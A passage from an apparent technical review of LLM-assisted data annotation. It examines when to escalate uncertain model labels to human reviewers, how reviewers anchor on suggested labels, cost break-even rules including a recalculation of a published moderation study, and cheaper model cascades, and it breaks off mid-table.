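| Nakamura and colleagues | Disagreement among 13 models | Split among three coders | Average of 0.250 on split texts and 0.075 on unanimous ones |
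| Ibrahim and Zaki | One model's confidence | Spread of five politeness scores | Correlations of 0.03 to 0.14, in the wrong direction |
| Inoshita and colleagues | Variation in one model's labels | Variation in labels from three to five people | Correlations of 0.20 to 0.24 |
| Ni and colleagues | Share of annotators predicted by one model | Actual share | Stated shares beat repeated answers in 95% of comparisons on variance correlation |

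None of them compares one model's confidence with disagreement between models on the same items. Part of the gap could also come from the tasks, since choosing among 28 categories is harder than answering yes or no.

There is still good reason to expect disagreement between models to work better than low confidence. When a codebook leaves room for two readings, each model may settle on one and apply it with confidence. One model might label sarcasm about the council as hostile with a score of 0.93, while another labels it as harmless with a score of 0.91. Neither score would trigger a review, but the conflicting labels show that the correct label is unsettled.

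A team may be able to find some of the cases people disagree about by varying the prompt given to a single model. Nakamura and colleagues found that, for most of their models, small changes in the prompt altered labels more often on texts the human coders disagreed about. Running one model repeatedly could also indicate ambiguity, though how well this worked varied.

Confidence can also be weakly related to ambiguity just because models make more errors on ambiguous items. In the running example, suppose 150 of the 1,000 comments are ambiguous and the model matches the majority on two thirds of them, as in Nakamura and colleagues' results. Suppose also that the confidence score depends only on whether the label is right. As before, 15% of right labels and 47% of wrong ones fall below the threshold.

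| Comments | Escalated | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, label matches the majority | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Ambiguous, label differs from the majority | 23 | 27 | 50 |
| Clear, label right | 115 | 635 | 750 |
| Clear, label wrong | 47 | 53 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The pipeline escalates 38 of the 150 ambiguous comments, slightly more than the 30 expected if the team picked 200 comments at random, although the score contains no information about ambiguity itself. The other 112 go unreviewed, so a team looking for gaps in its codebook would miss most of the useful cases.

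### When models contradict each other, or share a mistake

An extreme case comes from *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026), which asked four models to sort 832 conditions in rules from six sources by whether they can be checked by a fixed procedure or need judgement. For example, a fixed procedure can check whether logs are kept for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure is adequate takes judgement. The models were Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 (70B).

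The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases, with kappas between 0.92 and 0.99. (Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.) On 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and US financial rules, kappas fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. At least one model disagreed with the others on 61% of these conditions, so people would have to review most of them if the pipeline escalated every disagreement.

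The contradictions ran almost entirely in one direction. GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 conditions checkable, and Llama called 145 checkable, including all but two of GPT-4o's. The two models disagreed on 108 conditions, and Llama called 106 of these checkable. They seem to rank the conditions similarly but set different thresholds for calling one checkable. If two models labelling comments have different standards for "hostile", their disagreements will likewise be mostly about comments that meet one standard but not the other.

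Rhodes describes these labels as confident, but the models had to choose one of two labels and weren't allowed to hedge, so the experiment can't show whether their confidence scores would have been high. Rewording the conditions did reveal some instability. Opus changed its label on 33% of the borderline conditions and 5% of the controls, while GPT-4o changed its label on 44% of the borderline conditions and 7% of the controls.

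It's also unclear how many of these conditions people would disagree about. The reference labels for the regulatory text came from an LLM. A human annotator sorted 53 of the financial rules, and agreement was similarly low, but one person's labels can't show whether other people would agree with them.

More detailed instructions raised the kappas on the regulatory text to between 0.55 and 0.69, but didn't make the models more accurate against the reference labels. This is also a reason to be cautious about Nakamura and colleagues' revised codebook, since they showed that it improved agreement, and labellers can agree without applying the concept correctly.

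Disagreement between models is least useful when they make the same mistake. On a set of 73 rules for an AI agent, all four models called conditions checkable too often. When all four agreed that a condition was checkable, they matched the reference labels only 83% of the time on these rules, compared with 97% on the regulatory text. A pipeline that escalated only disagreements would have kept all of the unanimous errors on the agent's rules.

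## Are escalated human labels as accurate as direct human annotation?

Escalated human labels are probably less accurate than direct human annotation, where people label every item without help from a model. The items that a model labels wrongly or with low confidence tend to be hard for people too, and reviewers who see the model's label before deciding may adopt it when it is wrong. But direct annotation also has errors, so a pipeline with escalation can match its overall accuracy if the model is accurate enough on the items that nobody reviews.

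### Three separate comparisons

The earlier calculations assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. Suppose instead that human annotators would correctly label 95% of the 800 comments the pipeline keeps, but only 70% of the 200 it escalates. Their accuracy across all 1,000 comments would then be 90%.

| Who labels | 800 kept comments | 200 escalated comments | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 65% | 85% |
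| People | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Pipeline with escalation | 90% (model) | 70% (people) | 86% |

People are 70% accurate on the 200 escalated comments, compared with 90% on the whole set. They are still slightly more accurate than the model, which gets 65% on the same 200. The finished dataset is 86% accurate, compared with 90% for direct annotation. Even when reviewers are more accurate than the model on escalated items, the finished dataset may be less accurate than one labelled entirely by people.

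The pipeline's accuracy is a weighted average:

hybrid accuracy = coverage × model accuracy on kept items + (1 − coverage) × human accuracy on escalated items

For the example, this is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.86.

The gain over the model alone depends only on the escalated comments. It is 0.20 × (0.70 − 0.65) = 0.01, so 200 reviews remove a net 10 errors, compared with 70 for perfect reviewers. Reviewers can also introduce errors. For example, they might reach the net 10 by correcting 40 of the model's 70 wrong labels and changing 30 of its 130 correct labels to wrong ones.

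If people label the escalated comments equally well in the pipeline and in direct annotation, the accuracy gap between the two depends only on the kept comments. The gap is 0.80 × (0.90 − 0.95) = −0.04, which means the pipeline is 4 percentage points less accurate. Better guidance on hard comments would improve both by the same amount, so it wouldn't close the gap.

### When escalation lowers accuracy

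Suppose human annotators were right on 60% of the escalated comments and 97.5% of the others. Their overall accuracy would still be 90%, but the pipeline's would be 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 84%. The team would have paid for 200 reviews and got a less accurate dataset than the model produces by itself.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that any threshold rule that switches between a model and a person will be less accurate than both on some possible dataset. The theorem applies when people or models each give a calibrated probability for a yes-or-no label and a fixed rule turns those probabilities into one decision. Only rules that always follow the same participant are guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the least accurate participant on every dataset.

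The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often escalation backfires in practice. But the reason behind it applies to any pipeline. An annotator's average accuracy across all items no longer describes their accuracy on the items the model selects. A team that assumed its annotators' 90% average accuracy held for the 200 escalated comments would expect 180 correct labels but get 140.

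### How well do people label deferred items?

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster et al., 2021) tested people on images that a model had deferred to humans. The model was an image classifier, not an LLM, and it judged whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. It deferred about 1% of the images, and its accuracy was 97.8% on the images it kept and 57.7% on those it deferred.

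Individual volunteers who had labelled the images for an earlier project were right 96.1% of the time, measured against the volunteers' consensus. Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 participants online and showed each one 80 deferred images. When participants were given no information about the model, they were right on 58.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Harder images explain only part of this drop. The participants were different people from the volunteers and had completed only a short training exercise. Each volunteer's labels had also helped form the consensus, which raises the volunteers' measured accuracy. The researchers chose the 80 images so that the model was wrong on half of them, compared with 42% of all deferred images.

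A comparison within the experiment avoids most of these problems. When participants didn't see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images the model had labelled correctly and 50.5% of those it had mislabelled, so people and the model tended to fail on the same images. Weighting these figures by the share of deferred images in each group gives an accuracy of about 60%, barely better than the model's 57.7%. At that rate, having people review all 1,297 deferred images in the test set would add about 25 correct labels.

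Reviewers with the same two rates would label about 122 of the 200 escalated comments correctly, fewer than the model's 130, but this estimate is probably too pessimistic for text labelling. Nobody can identify an animal that is too far away to see, whereas a reviewer who knows the rule on institutions can easily label "This council is a pack of thieves". Reviewers therefore add more when knowing the rules is enough to label the escalated items than when the items are hard for everyone.

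Some evidence suggests that LLMs and people struggle with the same texts. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Li and Conrad in which LLMs did well where human annotators did well and failed where annotators struggled to agree. This fits the finding that LLMs match the majority label less often on texts that divide human coders.

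### Should reviewers see the model's label?

Bondi and colleagues also varied what participants saw next to each image, and every participant judged 20 images in each of four conditions. The last two figures in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the study's averages.

| Information shown | Accuracy on deferred images |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 58.4% |
| That the model had deferred | 61.9% |
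| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they inferred that an image was difficult. Two experts who work with the Serengeti images took the same survey, and the message helped both. It might help less in a real review queue. Only half of the images in the experiment carried the message, but every item in a queue is escalated, so reviewers would soon stop noticing it.

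Seeing the prediction by itself lowered accuracy because participants anchored on it. On images that the model had mislabelled, accuracy fell by 8.7 points to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. On images that the model had labelled correctly, accuracy rose by only 5.1 points. According to Bondi and colleagues, the gain was smaller than the loss because most participants already agreed with the model when it was right, so its prediction changed fewer answers.

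The prediction also had more influence on people who were unsure. It raised agreement with the model by 11.6 percentage points when participants had low confidence in their answers and by 4.5 points when they had high confidence. Escalation would therefore tend to show reviewers the model's label on the items where they are most likely to copy it.

Showing reviewers the model's label can raise or lower overall accuracy, depending on how often the model is right about the escalated items. With a gain of 5.1 points when the label is right and a loss of 8.7 when it is wrong, overall accuracy rises if more than 8.7 / (5.1 + 8.7) = 63% of the labels are right. In the running example, 65% are, so reviewers who saw the labels would get about seven more of the 130 comments the model labelled correctly right, and about six fewer of the 70 it labelled incorrectly.

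The reviewers' overall accuracy would hardly change, but they would catch about 34 model errors instead of 40. Because the purpose of escalation is to catch errors, a team that checked only overall accuracy would overlook the harm.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, found a similar pattern with LLM labels. They trained a verifier, a separate model that scores each LLM label using features of the text, the label and the LLM's explanation. People then relabelled the items with the lowest scores. Some saw no LLM output, some saw the LLM's label, and others saw its label and explanation.

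On SNLI, a dataset where annotators judge how two sentences relate logically, people were most accurate when they saw both the label and the explanation. On stance detection, there was no statistically significant difference between the three groups.

Megagon, the research lab behind the study, reports in a summary that the effect again depended on whether the LLM was right. When it was, people were more accurate the more help they had. When it was wrong, seeing its label made them less accurate, and adding the explanation made no difference. On SNLI, the LLM may have been right about enough of the selected items for the gains to outweigh the losses.

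*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports a much smaller comparison, on sentiment and emotion labels. Two annotators first checked the LLM's labels on 40 texts, and they agreed with each other and with the LLM 70% to 80% of the time. When they worked without the LLM's labels, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer. Two people and 40 texts are too few to measure a small anchoring effect. The comparison also measured agreement rather than accuracy, and the annotators had no label definitions to check their answers against.

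Some tools are designed to limit anchoring without hiding the model's output. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, shows reviewers a suggested label but makes them select one themselves instead of clicking "approve" or "reject". Yi shows reviewers two conflicting model outputs. If there are only two possible labels, such as "hostile" and "not hostile", this is equivalent to blind review because the reviewer can't tell which label to favour. With more labels, reviewers may still overlook a correct one that neither model suggested.

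### When assisted labels become the reference

Anchoring causes a further problem if the team uses the reviewed labels to measure its model's accuracy. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main task, workers labelled 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, using a codebook with 20 specific labels. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

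A control group worked without suggestions. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as a line of text, as text attributing them to an AI, or already highlighted in the form. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels in the control group, and between 81% and 87% in the groups that saw them.

Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. People in the text conditions still anchored on the suggestions even though they had to select every label themselves, so the safeguard in *Project Kaleidoscope* may be weak. Unanimity increased most with the form that highlighted labels, where all five people chose 38% of the suggested labels, compared with 8% in the control group.

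Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4's labels against each group's majority labels. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the control group and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions as text. For Llama 3.1 (70B), the equivalent scores were 0.44 and 0.79. Each model's labels were the same in both tests, so the scores were higher only because the reference labels had moved towards the model's.

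The running example shows how this could mislead a team. Blind reviewers would agree with the model on 130 of the 200 escalated comments, of which both would label 100 correctly and 30 wrongly. They would reject the model's label on the other 70, and would be right on 40 of those. Suppose that reviewers who see the model's labels accept half of the 70 they would otherwise have rejected.

| | Blind review | Review with the model's label shown |
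|---|---|---|
| Model labels that reviewers accept | 130 | 165 |
| Model's apparent accuracy | 65% | 82.5% |
| Model errors that reviewers correct | 40 | 20 |
| Right labels that reviewers spoil | 30 | 15 |
| Reviewers' actual accuracy | 70% | 67.5% |

The model appears far more accurate on these comments, although its labels haven't changed and the reviewed labels have become slightly worse. The team might conclude that most of its escalations are unnecessary and lower the threshold. The same bias may have affected the expert review in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*.

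Agreement between reviewers isn't a safe check either, because people who see the same suggestion will agree more often whether or not it is right. Schroeder and colleagues also found that people who saw suggestions were more confident in their work, but no faster. They averaged 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt on the New York data, against 54 in the control group. They probably spent part of the extra time answering an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were.

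The suggestions also changed the counts that a researcher might publish. In the control group, the majority labelled 4 of the 200 excerpts as describing people who based their vaccination decisions on data. In the group that saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, the majority applied that label to 19. This reason would look rare in the control group's results, but in the other group's results it tied for the second most common personal motivation.

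The assisted labels were not necessarily worse. With 20 labels to choose from, people could easily have overlooked some that applied, and a suggestion might have reminded them. Separating useful reminders from anchoring would require reference labels from experts who hadn't seen any suggestions. The two models also agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either did with the control group, which could mean that people missed labels or that the models shared a different reading of the codebook.

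The crowd workers had no special knowledge of the subject, and many of the labels were matters of interpretation, so experts with a precise codebook might copy the model's labels less often. But the excerpts weren't selected for low confidence. If people rely on a model more when they are unsure, as Bondi and colleagues found, copying could be more common on escalated items.

### Mistakes in direct human annotation

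Direct human annotation avoids anchoring on a model's label, but people working through thousands of items overlook things. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) examines labels that Duolingo, a language-learning company, uses to match sentences to the characters who speak them. For example, a sentence about the speaker's grandchildren gets the label "elderly". Annotators labelled the original collection without seeing any model output, and the researchers later revised the labels for a subset.

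The annotators' original labels had a precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes when judged against the revised labels, so the labels they applied were nearly always right. But recall was often around 0.5, meaning that they often missed about half of the sentences that should have had a given label. Recall was above 0.8 only for "male" and "female". In several cases, an LLM found a label that annotators had missed, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

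When a label is rare, annotators, like models, can miss many cases of it and still have high overall accuracy. If 50 of 1,000 comments are hostile, and annotators find 25 of them and wrongly call one harmless comment hostile, their recall is 50% but their overall accuracy is 97.4%. If a model also labelled the 25 missed comments "not hostile", a comparison with the annotators' labels would count all 25 as correct.

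Routine annotation probably misses less than the recall figures suggest, because Gao and colleagues chose about two items on which the LLM and the original labels disagreed for every one on which they agreed. Suppose a dataset has 100 vegetarian speakers, of whom annotators found 90 and an LLM found all 100. In a sample of the ten disagreements and five of the agreements, the annotators' recall would be 33%, although it was 90% across all 100 speakers.

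Some of the apparent omissions also result from changes in the rules. The revised guidelines extended "adult" to sentences about professional, financial and civic responsibilities, so an annotator who had followed the old rules could seem to have missed a label. Differences between languages also suggest that some disagreements came from the rules annotators followed. For "male" and "female", the original and revised labels agreed almost perfectly in Japanese and Italian but hardly at all in English and Chinese, because annotators had used different rules for inferring a speaker's gender.

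*LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) found signs that human annotators missed passages in a different kind of task, marking propaganda or errors in computer-generated text. The researchers judged LLM annotations without knowing their source. The annotations they judged correct overlapped with the human annotations on only 24% of characters, or 51% by a more lenient measure. People may have missed many of these passages, although part of the gap could come from marking the same problem with different boundaries.

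Other errors come from people who misunderstand the task. *Auto-Features* (2026), a study that matches phrases in car adverts to a list of features, used an LLM's labels to check 44 annotator accounts. Two accounts agreed with the LLM far less than annotators agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.03 and 0.23 against 0.64. A manual review of their records confirmed that they had misread the task. For example, the phrase "Alarm" had been linked to a power socket and a leather steering wheel.

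The two accounts had produced only 30 of the 5,440 records, so this was a small problem. The manual review matters more than the numbers, because an annotator can also disagree with an LLM for good reasons. Removing every annotator whose labels differed from the model's would make the reference labels resemble the model's, as the suggestions did in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

Some of the labels that people get "wrong" on escalated comments may be defensible answers to ambiguous items instead of mistakes.

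*VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a way to distinguish labelling errors from ambiguous items. Annotators explained their labels for 500 sentence pairs, then judged whether each label and its explanation made sense together. A label that no one can justify is probably an error, while different labels with good explanations suggest that the item is ambiguous. The method is slow, requiring 7,732 judgments for 1,933 explanations. GPT-4 was the best automatic substitute but was still worse than people at finding the errors.

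### Can the finished dataset match direct annotation?

A pipeline that escalates uncertain cases can be as accurate as direct human annotation if the model is at least as accurate as people on the items it keeps. In the running example, people would label 95% of the kept comments correctly and the model 90%. If tired annotators got only 88% of them right, the pipeline would produce the better dataset, provided that its reviewers still got 70% of the escalated comments right. TikTok's pipeline also found it easier to match the accuracy of human labels on sexually suggestive videos because those labels were only modestly accurate.

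Keeping fewer model labels also narrows the gap. Suppose the team keeps the model's labels only for the 500 comments with a score of 0.95, where the model is right 93.6% of the time and people would be right 96% of the time. The pipeline's accuracy is then only 1.2 percentage points below direct annotation, down from 4 points, but people have to label the other half of the comments.

Some studies report that people and LLMs together do better than either alone. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) cites an experiment in which combining crowd workers' labels with GPT-4's gave higher accuracy than either source. *From Conversation to Automation* (2025) cites two studies in which collaboration beat both people and models. Combining labels can work because people and models make partly different mistakes, but each item needs a human label as well as a model label. A pipeline that escalates only a fifth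 of its items can't correct errors in the rest, so these results don't show that escalation would do as well.

None of these studies makes all three comparisons on one dataset with the same annotators. Bondi and colleagues come closest, but they estimated the whole system's accuracy from the volunteers' earlier labels instead of from the answers people gave in the experiment.

A team could make all three comparisons on its own data by asking its usual reviewers to label a random sample of all the comments, without showing them the model's labels or which comments it would escalate. The reference labels would need to come from other people, ideally experts who hadn't seen either set of labels. Using the reviewers' majority label as the reference would unfairly favour direct annotation, and showing the experts the model's labels first would favour the model. The sample should also include enough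 escalated comments to compare the reviewers with the model on them. With 200 escalated comments, the margin of error for the reviewers' accuracy is about six percentage points, larger than the five-point difference in the running example.

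## What does escalation cost, and when does it pay?

Escalation pays when the errors that reviewers remove would have cost more than the reviews. If reviewers were perfect, a team should escalate any label whose probability of being wrong exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong label. Because reviewers also make mistakes, the team should instead compare that ratio with how much a review lowers the probability of an error. Escalation can therefore lose money even when it finds many errors. One published saving in content moderation almost disappears when each caught error is counted only once.

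### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that the model's label is right, c the cost of a review and L the cost of a wrong label in the finished data. With perfect reviewers, Chow's rule is then to escalate when

1 − p > c / L

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that 1 − c/L is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost if confidence is calibrated. It also proves that a constant bias in the confidence scores raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more.

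If a reviewer gets the label wrong with probability r, a review costs c + rL on average, while keeping the model's label costs (1 − p)L. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the rule for this case, which is to escalate when

(1 − p) − r > c / L

The left side is how much a review reduces the probability of an error. In the running example, suppose a review costs $1 and a wrong label costs $5, so c/L = 0.20 and the threshold for perfect reviewers is 0.80, as before. If reviewers are wrong 30% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.50. Even the comments with the lowest score, 0.60, have the right label 57.5% of the time, which is still above the threshold.

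The next table shows the cost of escalating the five score groups from the earlier example. As in the comparison with direct annotation, the fallible reviewers are right on 70% of the comments with scores of 0.60 or 0.75 and on 95% of the rest. The table leaves out the cost of the model's own labels because it is the same in every row except the last, where the team wouldn't need them.

| Comments reviewed | Reviews | Errors left, perfect reviewers | Cost | Errors left, fallible reviewers | Cost |
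|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 150 | $750 | 150 | $750 |
| Score of 0.60 | 80 | 116 | $660 | 140 | $780 |
| 0.75 or lower | 200 | 80 | $600 | 140 | $900 |
| 0.85 or lower | 300 | 58 | $590 | 123 | $915 |
| 0.90 or lower | 500 | 32 | $660 | 107 | $1,035 |
| All | 1,000 | 0 | $1,000 | 100 | $1,500 |

With perfect reviewers, the original threshold of 0.80 saves $150, because removing 70 errors is worth $350 and the 200 reviews cost $200. Reviewing the comments with a score of 0.85 would save another $10, since 22% of their labels are wrong. The team misses that saving because the scores are slightly overconfident.

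With fallible reviewers, the same 200 reviews remove a net 10 errors, worth $50, so the team loses $150. It would break even only if a wrong label cost as much as 20 reviews. The net gain comes entirely from the 80 comments scored 0.60, where reviewers make 24 errors and the model makes 34. Reviewing only those comments would pay if a wrong label cost more than eight reviews. On the 120 comments scored 0.75, reviewers are wrong as often as the model, so reviewing them loses money however much an error costs.

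The comments with the lowest confidence aren't always the best ones to review. In this example, review lowers the error rate by 12.5 percentage points for comments with a confidence score of 0.60 and by 17 points for those at 0.85, which people find much easier. The jump in reviewer accuracy between 0.75 and 0.85 is invented, but the same pattern can happen whenever the model and the reviewers struggle with the same items.

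### Different errors and limited reviewers

A single threshold is also appropriate only if every wrong label costs the same. Suppose that leaving a hostile comment labelled "not hostile" costs $10, while the opposite mistake costs $2. With $1 reviews and perfect reviewers, the team should escalate "not hostile" labels with a confidence below 0.90 and "hostile" labels with a confidence below 0.50. With only two labels, the chosen label always has a confidence of at least 0.50, so the team would keep every "hostile" label.

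Many teams have a fixed number of reviewer hours instead of a price per review. They should rank items by the value of a review, which is the expected fall in error cost divided by the time the review takes. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compared this ranking with one based only on the risk of error. When reviewers had time for 20% of the outputs, the two rankings were nearly tied on exposure to wrong answers. Ranking by review value did better on a second measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which kinds of error a reviewer can act on.

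Review queues add a delay that grows quickly as reviewers near full capacity. Suppose comments arrive at random and one reviewer can handle ten an hour on average. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from arrival to a finished review is half an hour if eight comments arrive per hour, one hour if nine do and two hours if 9.5 do. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.88 in the running example sends 50% more comments to review, which could leave a team that was comfortably within its capacity with a backlog that never clears.

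*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) models moderation with a delay that depends on which posts the algorithm admits to the queue and the order in which people review them. During the delay, a harmful post may stay up or a harmless one may stay down, and the algorithm has to wait for the human labels it learns from. A research team labelling old comments can tolerate a long queue much more easily than a platform can.

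### Costs that are easy to leave out

The reference labels for choosing a threshold cost money too. If the team has three people label a random sample of 200 comments at $1 per label, the sample costs $600. The pipeline with perfect reviewers saves $150 per 1,000 comments, so the sample pays for itself only after 4,000 comments. Each new codebook needs a new labelled sample.

Hard items often need more than one reviewer. If a second person checks every disagreement with the model, as at TikTok, the running example needs 70 more reviews even with perfect reviewers, which cuts the net saving from $150 to $80. Asking three people to label every escalated comment would cost $600, more than the $350 that perfect reviewers could save.

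Extra reviewers improve accuracy if their mistakes are independent. The majority of three people who are each right 70% of the time is right 78% of the time. Using three reviewers would remove a net 27 errors instead of 10, but it would cost three times as much. The team would break even if a wrong label cost as much as about 22 reviews, compared with 20 for single reviewers. If a comment is hard for everyone, the three reviewers will often make the same mistake, so the gain would be smaller.

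Escalated items may also take longer to review than ordinary ones. If the team based its estimate of $1 per review on ordinary comments and the escalated ones take 1.75 times as long, 200 reviews cost $350 and the saving disappears, even if the reviewers make no mistakes.

Two studies give some idea of how much time and money human annotation takes. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, crowd workers took 129 seconds on average to mark errors in a computer-generated text. They cost about $500 per 1,000 texts, compared with $3.60 for OpenAI's o3-mini. *AnnoABSA* (2026) tested a tool for labelling opinions about particular aspects of a product or service. Annotators took 24.2 seconds per example with model suggestions and 34.8 seconds without, though the test appears to have had only eight participants.

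*AnnoABSA* also cites a 73% time saving in finding propaganda in tweets. Schroeder and colleagues, who found no saving, cite a 2024 study in which coders took longer with suggestions. So a team can't assume that showing the model's label will speed up reviews. All these figures are averages over a study's items, so they don't show how much longer the low-confidence items take.

If suggestions did cut review time by 30%, the 200 reviews would cost $140. With the anchoring assumed earlier, reviewers would leave five more errors, which would cost $25, so the team would save a net $35. Escalation still wouldn't be cheaper than keeping every model label.

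### A cost study in content moderation

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested whether selective escalation lowers the total cost of moderation. Seven of the nine authors work for Zefr, a content moderation company. The team used 1,680 English texts, labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. For the texts, each decision about a category counted as a separate item.

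The LLMs answered "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "inconclusive". One meant that the evidence was insufficient and the other that the policy didn't settle the case. This distinction is useful because a platform can send cases with insufficient evidence to a senior reviewer and revise the policy where it has gaps.

A separate meta-model then predicted whether the LLM's answer was right, using token probabilities, the LLM's stated confidence and its "inconclusive" answers. The meta-model was a ridge regression, a linear model that limits the size of its weights. Bachar and colleagues compared escalating on its predictions with escalating on token probabilities alone. Asking the LLM to reason step by step made it more confident without improving calibration, so they left those results out.

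The paper priced reviews by the time they took and wrong labels by the business lost when customers leave. A review cost 0.64 times as much as a wrong label, so by the break-even rule, a review pays only if the label is at least 64% likely to be wrong.

For gpt-4o-mini on the text dataset, never escalating cost $127. Escalating based on maximum token probability sent 339 items to review and cost more, at $138. Using the meta-model sent 148 items to review and cost $38.

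The paper doesn't list how many errors each method caught, but its F1 scores are enough to work this out. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for right labels and the F1 for wrong ones. For maximum probability, the two published scores were 64.96% and 81.27%, so the F1 for wrong labels must be 2 × 64.96 − 81.27 = 48.65%. The test set had 150 errors, which gives

errors caught = F1 for wrong labels × (reviews + all errors) / 2 = 0.4865 × (339 + 150) / 2 ≈ 119

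The same calculation gives about 105 for the meta-model. It caught slightly fewer errors with less than half the reviews.

The cost formula is a bigger problem:

cost = L × missed errors + (c − L) × caught errors + c × needless escalations

A caught error already lowers the cost because it no longer counts as a missed one. Subtracting L for it again counts the same benefit twice. Bachar and colleagues describe the cost as relative to always trusting the LLM, but on that scale always trusting it would cost $0, not $127. The total should be

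cost = L × missed errors + c × reviews

The table gives the published costs and two corrections, all calculated from the recovered counts. The first correction removes the double credit from the published dollar figures. The second recalculates everything from the stated ratio of 0.64, because the published figures imply a slightly higher price per review.

| gpt-4o-mini, text dataset | Never escalate | Maximum probability | Meta-model |
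|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0 | 339 | 148 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 119 | 105 |
| Needless escalations | 0 | 220 | 43 |
| Missed errors | 150 | 31 | 45 |
| Published cost | $127 | $138 | $38 |
| Without the double credit | $127 | $239 | $127 |
| At the stated ratio | $127 | $210 | $118 |

The two escalation methods still rank in the same order, but the saving over never escalating shrinks from 70% to between zero and 7%. This is because about 71% of the labels that the meta-model escalated were wrong, just above the 64% needed for escalation to break even, compared with 35% for maximum probability.

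The same calculation gives even less favourable results for the other models. At the stated ratio, the meta-model beats maximum probability for six of the seven LLMs tested on text, but beats never escalating for only two. For all nine LLMs tested on the video dataset, the meta-model costs more than never escalating.

These corrections slightly understate how well the method could do, because Bachar and colleagues also used the faulty formula to choose the threshold. Counting the benefit twice halves the break-even point, so the formula makes review worthwhile for any label that is more than 32% likely to be wrong. The corrected formula would have given a threshold that sent fewer labels to review and probably lowered the cost.

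The conclusion also depends heavily on the low cost of an error. If a wrong label cost as much as five reviews, as in the running example, never escalating would cost the equivalent of 750 reviews, compared with 494 for maximum probability and 373 for the meta-model, so both methods would save money. Maximum probability catches 14 more errors than the meta-model but needs 191 more reviews, so it would be cheaper only if an error cost more than about 14 reviews.

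The paper also tests other cost ratios, but the reported numbers can't be right. The total cost for gpt-4o-mini is 78 when a review costs 0.4 times as much as an error, 38 at 0.64 and 178 at 0.9. With the threshold fixed, the total can't fall as reviews become more expensive.

The calculation also leaves out reviewer error and the cost of labelling the training data. If reviewers got 30% of the escalated labels wrong, a review would lower the error probability by about 41 percentage points, well short of the 64 needed. The roughly 3,500 labelled examples used to train the meta-model would cost about $1,900, at the $0.54 or so per review implied by the stated ratio. At a saving of $9 on a test set of about 900 items, recovering that cost would take nearly 200,000 items.

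### Cheaper alternatives to human review

A pipeline can send uncertain items to a stronger model instead of a person, which is called a cascade. The break-even rule is the same, with the stronger model's price as c and its error rate as r. Because c is usually a fraction of a cent, whether escalation is worthwhile depends mostly on whether the stronger model makes fewer mistakes than the first on the escalated items.

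Ibrahim and Zaki tested cascades that kept confident labels from Jev, a decision model, and sent the rest to an LLM. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the second model and a threshold of 0.8, the cascade had a median accuracy of 0.674 over 15 tasks, compared with 0.678 for Gemini alone, and cost 56% as much. A cascade from Jev to Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than Haiku alone (0.639 against 0.622) and cost 27% as much. A cascade can be more accurate than its second model because the two models make different mistakes.

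In dollars, though, the cascade saves only about $0.38 of the roughly $0.86 it cost to label 1,000 items with Gemini alone. The accuracy gap of 0.4 percentage points is small enough to be due to chance, but if it is real, the cascade adds four errors per 1,000 items and is worth using only if a wrong label costs less than about ten cents. That may be true when a team labels millions of posts to estimate a trend, but not for a test set where each label matters.

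A stronger model can't fix errors that it shares with the first one. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used Jev to choose the better of two AI-written answers to a question, with GPT-6 as the second judge. Jev made 75 errors on JudgeBench, a test that requires checking whether answers are correct. GPT-6 was right on 60 of those cases and wrong on the other 15. It also got nine cases wrong that Jev got right, so escalating those cases would introduce new errors.

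*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested the same kind of routing with newer models and with Claude Opus 5.5 as the second judge. Subramanian chose each threshold on 30% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The table covers JudgeBench and LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows the instructions.

| First judge and test | Escalated to Opus | Accuracy of the cascade | Accuracy of Opus alone |
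|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14, LLMBar | 10% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
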